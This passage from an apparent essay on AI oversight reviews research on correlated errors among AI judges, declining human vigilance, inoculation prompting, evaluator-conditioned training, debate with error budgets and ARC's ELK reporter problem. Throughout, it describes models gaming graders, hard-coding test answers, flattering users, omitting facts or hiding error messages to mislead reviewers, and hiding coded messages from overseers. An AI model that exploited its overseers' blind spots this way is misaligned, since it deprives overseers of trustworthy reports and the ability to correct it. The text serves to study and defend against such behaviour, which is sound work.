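Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine leading models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

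To measure the overlap, Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics. If k judges' errors have an average correlation φ, the judges carry as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

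The correct answer in this test was whatever most of 100 people chose, and people disagreed on many of the questions, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings. But in about half of the cases where all nine judges were wrong, they saw a contradiction that most people didn't. A model that learned this pattern could predict the verdict of the whole panel.

The overlap in judges' errors may grow as judges improve. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Errors were more correlated among the most accurate frontier judges they tested, including judges from different companies. Yue and Vance found the same kind of overlap in their judges' doubts about former states. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training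 answers, and the models trained on that vote gave up 85 and 95 percent of the former-state capitals they had known.

Changing the type of judge doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with another kind of AI judge, called a decision model, on scoring work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to use more effort. This could be because the two kinds of judge had similar training, or because both read the criteria more literally than people do.

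A judge can also make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how similar two models are by how much their mistakes overlap. It found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would also have given. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one large comparison found that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on one set of benchmarks.

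When a model and its judge share a mistaken belief, a policy that tracks the task and one that models the overseer would give the same wrong answer and earn the same reward. But if the model later learns the truth, it loses reward for saying so, and training favors its old answer. A model that improves faster than its judge will therefore have to choose between truth and reward more and more often. It also doesn't have to discover by chance which wrong answers win approval, because it used to give them sincerely.

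Litvak (2026) found less overlap. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The difference from Kohli's result is probably partly due to how the researchers combined the judges. In a vote, most judges have to see the mistake, while Litvak counted an error as caught if any one system reported it. That rule also includes every system's false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure, so a grader that rejected work whenever any reviewer complained might reject a lot of good work.

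In all seven errors that no system caught, Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting something false. The sample is small, and the errors were planted by a person, not chosen by a model trained against the reviewers. Still, the result suggests that such a model might learn to leave out facts, since this is one of the easier ways to mislead a reader. The software assistant that hid its error messages gained its reward in the same way.

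Reviewers from different families may also help catch errors that depend on knowledge. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a model of the same size from another family checked answers to multiple-choice exam questions as well as a much stronger model did, but the stronger model did better on open trivia questions. Those answers had not been trained against a judge, and answers that a model has learned to write for one judge may fool others too. Wang describes a 2026 study by Zhou in which models trained against AI judgments won approval more often without becoming more accurate, and the errors they learned also fooled judges from other families. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) concludes more broadly that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence.

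### People who check less

A person's verdict is more independent evidence than another model's, but only if the person checks the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI weakens the abilities it requires. People who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. And when they rarely do the work themselves, they lose the skill to notice problems. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill in 1983 as an irony of automation, since the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for the cases it can't handle.

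Mitchell and colleagues then describe how this could affect training. A tired overseer approves plans that are fluent and easy to skim. If developers treat her approvals as a sign of success, training will favor confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. In terms of the reward gap, the model would no longer have to find questions on which the overseer is already wrong, because it could raise her error rate by the way it writes.

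Nobody has measured this loop in a training run. The evidence for its parts mostly comes from people using AI tools at work. Experienced programmers, for instance, often assume that an agent will do what its plan describes and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that such effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas a person using an agent has to authorize actions while trying to follow a long plan. Their reply seems right for people who use agents all day. Paid raters who judge outputs for training are in a better position, because their employer can limit their hours, rotate their tasks and test them.

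A more accurate model may make vigilance harder to maintain. A rater who reads 100 answers a day will find about ten mistakes a day if one answer in ten is wrong. If one in a thousand is wrong, she will find about one every two working weeks, and she may reasonably doubt that checking is still worthwhile. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper about controlling AI output in high-risk work, cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon showing that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as the AI becomes more accurate. The paper also gives an example in which AI triples the number of applications to a review agency, and harmful approvals rise by half even though better screening halves the agency's error rate.

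Automated overseers can also start to check less carefully. Some of the judges in Elasky and colleagues' study stopped working through problems themselves once they had a critic to summarize. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the grader's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial. The grader's weights stayed fixed, so something in the work it was reading must have led it to check less.

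Developers can detect this kind of decline more easily than they can detect subtle mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the overseer catches, and also tracking whether she spends less time on each review while her approval rate stays the same. Planted errors give developers a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on the overseer's judgment, but someone has to think of the errors, so they will test for the kinds people already know about.

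### Why a subtle mistake may not pay

Subtler mistakes usually appear less often in the feedback, and if each is a separate accident, the model may learn nothing general from them. Yue and Vance tested this with judges that wrongly accepted some answers. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The models had memorized individual wrong answers and learned little about their judge.

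Another grader was designed to make mistakes with no pattern a model could discover. After training, it accepted 83 to 85 percent of the model's wrong answers on the training questions but 35 to 36 percent on new questions, the rate expected by chance. An overseer whose remaining mistakes have no discoverable pattern is probably good enough, even if nobody can find them all.

Rarity is much less protection if the mistakes have something simple in common. When Yue and Vance set the verdicts on the twelve former-state capitals by hand, one model refused 31 percent of the unseen capitals when they rejected none of the twelve and 85 percent when they rejected four, in a training set of 750 questions. The model could tell from the question alone that it concerned a former state, and it already had the alternative answer, "I don't know". To get a subtle false approval, the model usually has to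 recognize the situation and also produce a wrong answer good enough to pass.

Better overseers seem to make this slower and less complete. In Wang's experiments with one family of judges, the weakest judge's rate of false approvals took 14 to 17 training steps to rise 30 percent of the way to its maximum, while the strongest judge's took 45 to 49. By the end, the weakest judge approved nearly all wrong answers and the strongest about half. Wang cautions that his twelve combinations of model and judge are too few to show whether the judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the model. Judges of similar size from different families also differed widely, accepting 47, 76 and 89 percent of wrong answers by the end of training with the smaller of the trained models.

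Similarly, in ARC's sequence, a reporter that imitates the observer has to consider only the few weaknesses that would occur to her. One that matches the operator has to consider all 100, and one that matches an operator with AI help has to reason with everything the assistants have taught her. Each reporter does more work than the last, so honest answers might become the easier option for training to find. ARC was uncertain about this because honest answers could also become harder to extract as the predictor grew.

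Many subtle mistakes also do little harm. If an expert needs a week to find an error in a travel plan, the error probably won't spoil the trip, and a summary with a slightly wrong emphasis may be hard to fault because it is nearly right. In those cases, improving the overseer works as developers hope, because the remaining errors are close to the truth. But an error can also be hard to notice for reasons unrelated to its importance. In the vault example, the theft is invisible because the thief controls what the camera shows, but the owner has still lost the diamond. Reviewers can expect most of the mistakes they miss to be small if they can see what an agent did, but not if they see only the agent's account.

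## Training methods that lower the payoff without a better overseer

Developers can also leave the overseer's mistakes in place and change what the model learns from them. Suppose the biology teacher won't give up her old textbook. Her school could print "answer as the textbook does" at the top of the test, tell students which textbook the marker uses, or adjust the marks afterward. Researchers have proposed a version of each for AI models but have tested only the first two.

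### Asking for the bad answer

In inoculation prompting, developers who know which bad behavior their training data or rewards encourage add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for it. They remove the instruction when they put the model to use. The idea is that a model that was asked for the behavior has less reason to learn it as a general habit. Similarly, a student whose test asks for the textbook's answer is following instructions when she writes it, so she has less reason to conclude that she should always tell teachers what they believe.

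In one of the first tests, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model entirely on Python solutions that cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one test shown in the prompt. When the training prompts asked for code that passed only that test, the model later wrote correct solutions more often and cheated less than one trained with ordinary prompts. With two of the four training instructions tested, it did better than before training. The researchers think it still learned to follow instructions and write valid Python from the cheating examples.

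They also trained a model on conversations in which a user proposed an answer to a math problem and the assistant praised it. The user was always right, so the model learned to agree, and it kept agreeing when users were wrong. Instructing it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced its agreement with wrong users. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

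The technique can also limit how far bad behavior spreads. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it hostile or deceptive in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same short title, produced this effect in GPT-4.1 with three sets of training examples. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example nearly eliminated the effect in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behavior. The researchers suggest that the line makes the bad examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior elsewhere.

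Inoculation changes what the model learns from being rewarded for an exploit, but the exploit still earns full reward during training, so the reward gap remains. In the most favorable result, *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small models exploited a loophole almost every time when the prompt included the inoculation line used in training, and almost never when it was removed. But a model that exploits a loophole on every training task gets little practice at the intended task.

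The bad behavior can also come back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment and found that the inoculated model behaved well under ordinary prompts but gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". This prompt did not have the same effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on a few examples in which the assistant answered personal questions as Hitler would. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time when a prompt used the examples' unusual format. Most of the inoculated models almost never did, but the rate was close to 100 percent under the inoculation instruction. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, often led them to call themselves Hitler.

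Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found a partial explanation for these odd triggers. Their inoculated models gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time by default and 48.1 percent under the inoculation prompt. A new prompt was more likely to bring out the bad behavior if it put the model into an internal state similar to the one it had been in during training, and this similarity was a better predictor than similarity in wording. Triggers are therefore hard to guess by reading prompts, but developers with access to a model's internals could search for them by measuring this similarity.

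Most of these experiments trained models on fixed examples, often written by a different model. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts and usually reasons before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two differences separately. They trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, then measured how often the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers. The rate was 21.6 percent when another model had written the training answers and 11.6 percent when GPT-4.1 had written them. With DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning in the training data cut the rate to 3.1 percent, from 18.4 percent in an earlier run. They also cite a 2025 Anthropic study in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in reinforcement learning, and say that Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training Claude.

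Inoculation doesn't always work this well in reinforcement learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which proposes a rival technique, reports that inoculated models still exploited the grader on coding tasks in 23 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the prompt, with wide margins of error. An untreated model did so in about 50 percent of cases when given its training prompt.

A developer also has to know about a mistake to write an instruction that asks for it, and the remaining mistakes may be the ones nobody has noticed. A broad instruction might help. In one instruction, Wichers and colleagues told the model only that its code would be judged on whether the test passed, which covers any trick that passes the test. But the model has to understand what the instruction asks for, and in all these experiments the researchers already knew which behavior they wanted to contain.

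### Telling the model who is judging

Evaluation-conditioned training gives the model a description of its overseer with every training example. At deployment, developers describe a better overseer than any the model trained with. Harris, Corra and colleagues tested this in two small experiments in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026).

In the first, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, checked one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer that was wrong half the time, and the model judged whether it was correct. Each problem had a suggestibility score s between 0.5 and 1.5, which set the reward for agreeing with the user. The model saw the score as a percentage, from 33 to 100.

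| | User's answer is right | User's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model says it is correct | 1 or s, whichever is larger | s |
| Model says it is incorrect | 0 | 1 |

By simple arithmetic that is not in the paper, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 point on average under this rule, the same as correcting it. A model that can't see the score therefore earns as much by always agreeing as by checking the sums. A model that can see the score earns the most by correcting wrong answers when the score is below 67 percent and agreeing with them when it is above. So the description of the overseer creates a reward gap in favor of modeling the overseer, and the developers then use what the model has learned.

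After training, the researchers told the model that the suggestibility level was 0 percent. It wrongly agreed with users 21.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without scores and 47.6 percent for one trained with random scores. Its accuracy was 73.8 percent, compared with 51.5 and 48.4 percent for those two models, respectively. These are averages over nine training runs, and in three of them the model stayed about as sycophantic as before. The original model wrongly agreed 47.4 percent of the time, so training with the flawed reward alone had not reduced the rate.

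The test at 0 percent was only a short step beyond training, because the model had already earned more for correcting users at every score from 33 to 67 percent and only had to keep doing so. The researchers also chose which version of the model to keep from each run by testing at 17 percent, a score they had held out of training. A developer could do this only with problems whose answers are already known.

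The second experiment required the model to generalize further. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, on political writing in four styles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with each example labeled by its style. They then gave it a label it had never seen, which asked for writing to suit an unbiased evaluator. An AI judge rated 64.8 percent of its pairs of answers on opposing views as even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent for a model trained on the same writing without labels.

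The original model, with no training on the biased writing, scored 82.0 percent when asked to be unbiased. Training without labels lowered even-handedness by about 32 points, and adding labels recovered 15 of them. Harris and colleagues say the original model doesn't bear on their question of whether a model can recover when its training data are biased. That is fair if developers need the training for something else. But the only benefit the study measured over the original model was a drop in refusals from 8.7 to 0.5 percent, so leaving the model alone would probably have been better.

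The method will fail if the model doesn't believe the description. The Alignment Research Center raised this problem in its 2022 *ELK prize results*, which reviewed proposals to label each training answer with how careful its human judge had been and then ask for the answer an extremely careful judge would give. It warned that the model would probably learn how the labels were actually produced, and might decide that a label no real judge could have earned was most likely a mistake. Harris and colleagues accept that a model might discount an implausible evaluator, but they expect it to take the description somewhat seriously because it is always somewhat unsure who is judging.

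A more capable model will have better reasons to doubt what it is told about its evaluators, which is partly why Højmark and colleagues planted beliefs through documents instead of prompts. If a model trained on descriptions of its evaluators concludes that no strict evaluator is watching, it has also learned how to satisfy a lenient one.

Harris and colleagues also answer the objection that developers will describe their evaluators wrongly. They think it is easier to describe the flaws in feedback accurately than to give the right feedback. That seems true for a known bias, such as a rater's politics. But for mistakes that nobody has noticed, the description will leave out the same things as the feedback.

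### Debate with an error budget

Developers may get some protection without describing the overseer's mistakes if they can limit how many there are. In a 2025 post, the UK AI Security Institute suggests a rule for debates in which one AI, Alice, argues that a claim is true and another, Bob, tries to refute it. When they can't settle a point themselves, they ask a person.

Suppose people answer at most a small share ε of possible questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob chooses up to that share of the questions. Whenever the person is asked one of them during the debate, Bob may replace her answer with any he likes.

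This lets Bob rebut a false claim that depends on human mistakes, because he can choose the questions that people get wrong and give the right answers instead. But he can also overrule correct answers, so Alice needs an argument that still works whichever answers he overrules. The post claims that if both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors in a share ε of the answers.

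Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1 percent, so Bob can overrule 100 answers. A claim that needs any 200 of 300 separate answers will win, while one that rests on a single expert's answer will lose. Alice therefore gains nothing by exploiting a rare human mistake, but true arguments with only narrow support also lose.

A commenter on the post asks how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare with people's answers. A reply suggests having teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of questions. If that isn't possible, developers could raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it a little. The second method would show how large an error budget the work can tolerate, but not how many mistakes people make.

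Another reader imagines a debate about whether a particular computer program will ever finish running, with a perfect source of answers replacing the person. Bob could overrule every answer about that program, since it is a tiny share of all possible programs, and Alice would then lose unless she could prove the answer without help. This looks like a serious problem for any question that depends on a few specialized facts, as many research questions do.

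The protocol would also be hard to run. Bob can't list every question he would overrule, so the post suggests freezing a copy of him before the debate and asking it about each question as it comes up. A random sample of questions would show whether the copy overrules too many. But the copy would have to foresee much of the debate, and the post doesn't say how to avoid this. Debaters can also steer toward questions that people get wrong, so a small budget measured on ordinary questions may not be enough.

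If the debaters' abilities are limited, Bob can cover only sets of mistakes he can describe efficiently. This may be less restrictive than it seems, because mistakes with a simple pattern are also the easiest for a model to learn to exploit.

### Adjusting for what the rater believes

Developers who know what their overseer mistakenly believes could reinterpret her ratings to account for it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out the mathematics. They start from an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People who watched on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. Lang and Forré would credit the approval to what the rater thought the hand did, rather than to what it actually did, as ordinary training does.

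In their model, people value an event for its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. The rating depends on how strongly the rater believes each feature is present:

rating = sum over features of (strength she believes the feature has × how much she values it)

To find the true value of the event, the developers would use the same formula with the features' actual strengths.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the overseer sees the hand in front of the ball, is sure it has grasped the ball, and gives the video 10. If the developers know what she believed, they can conclude that she values a grasp at 10, but not how she values a hand that only hovers near the ball. If she then watches from the side, sees a gap between hand and ball, and gives 0, they can conclude that she values hovering at 0. They can now correct the first video's score from 10 to 0, so the robot gains nothing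 from making a hover look like a grasp.

Without the view from the side, her ratings would be consistent with any value for hovering. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when, roughly, the beliefs she forms from her observations cover every combination of features that could occur. A mistake she makes every time, from every angle, may therefore leave the developers unable to work out what she wants.

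The corrections also depend on the developers being right about her beliefs. If she had seen the gap and was rewarding a careful approach, the developers would mistakenly credit the grasp. Lang and Forré don't think anyone can describe a person's beliefs exactly. They show that an inexact model is enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest adapting existing AI models to supply one. Their results are theoretical, and they leave experiments to later work.

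To score an event correctly, the developers also need to know what really happened. They could check the simulation in the robot's case, but they would need an honest reporter in the vault example.

### Penalizing the human simulator

ARC's researchers looked for ways to train such a reporter without perfect labels. They considered adding a second term to the training score that would penalize something the human simulator needs and the direct translator doesn't, or reward something only the direct translator can do. In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for ideas and received 197 proposals. The table lists some of the main kinds of proposal, with the counterexamples ARC described in its review of the results.

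| Training rewards a reporter for | Why this might favor honesty | How a dishonest reporter could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | Two scenes with the same footage get different honest answers when the diamond is missing from one | It uses the internal state like dice, to pick one of the explanations that fit the footage |
| Being hard to turn into a predictor of human behavior | The human simulator contains a description of how people reason | It contains the same description in scrambled form |
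| Using little of the predictor's internal state | The two kinds of reporter need different parts of it | What a person will believe sometimes takes less information to work out than the truth |
| Helping a second AI guess the predictor's internal state | True answers carry useful information about it | It hides coded information in its phrasing or in details that nobody can check |
| Changing its answers only slightly when the scene changes slightly | If thieves raise the screen a little faster each time, the simulator's answer flips once the camera misses it | A tiny change in the internal state, like adding the word "not", can mean a large change in the world |

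Simply penalizing long descriptions or long computation could backfire, because the direct translator may need more of both.

ARC's counterexamples describe what could happen, and ARC concedes in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that such situations may never arise in practice. Some also need stronger assumptions than others. It is easy to imagine a reporter that hides messages in its phrasing, but developers could probably stop this by allowing only short, fixed answers. The reporter would then have to hide messages in its choice of which unobserved facts to report, while keeping all its answers consistent, and ARC counted that as a further pessimistic assumption. ARC gave prizes to proposals whose counterexamples required such extra assumptions, so these penalties might still help in cases where those assumptions don't hold.

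Another proposal was to train a series of reporters, each for a slightly stronger predictor than the last. The first predictor would be simple enough that honesty was the easiest policy, and each later reporter would need only a small change to stay honest. ARC compares this to the common hope that a model which is honest early in training will remain so. The method could fail if a predictor develops a second, very different way of representing the world. The reporter would then have to learn a whole new method of translation at once, and adding a human simulator for that part might be easier. ARC expects this to produce a reporter that reports honestly on some of what the predictor knows and gives the answers a person would believe about the rest. Such a reporter would pass any test that drew only on the part it translates honestly.
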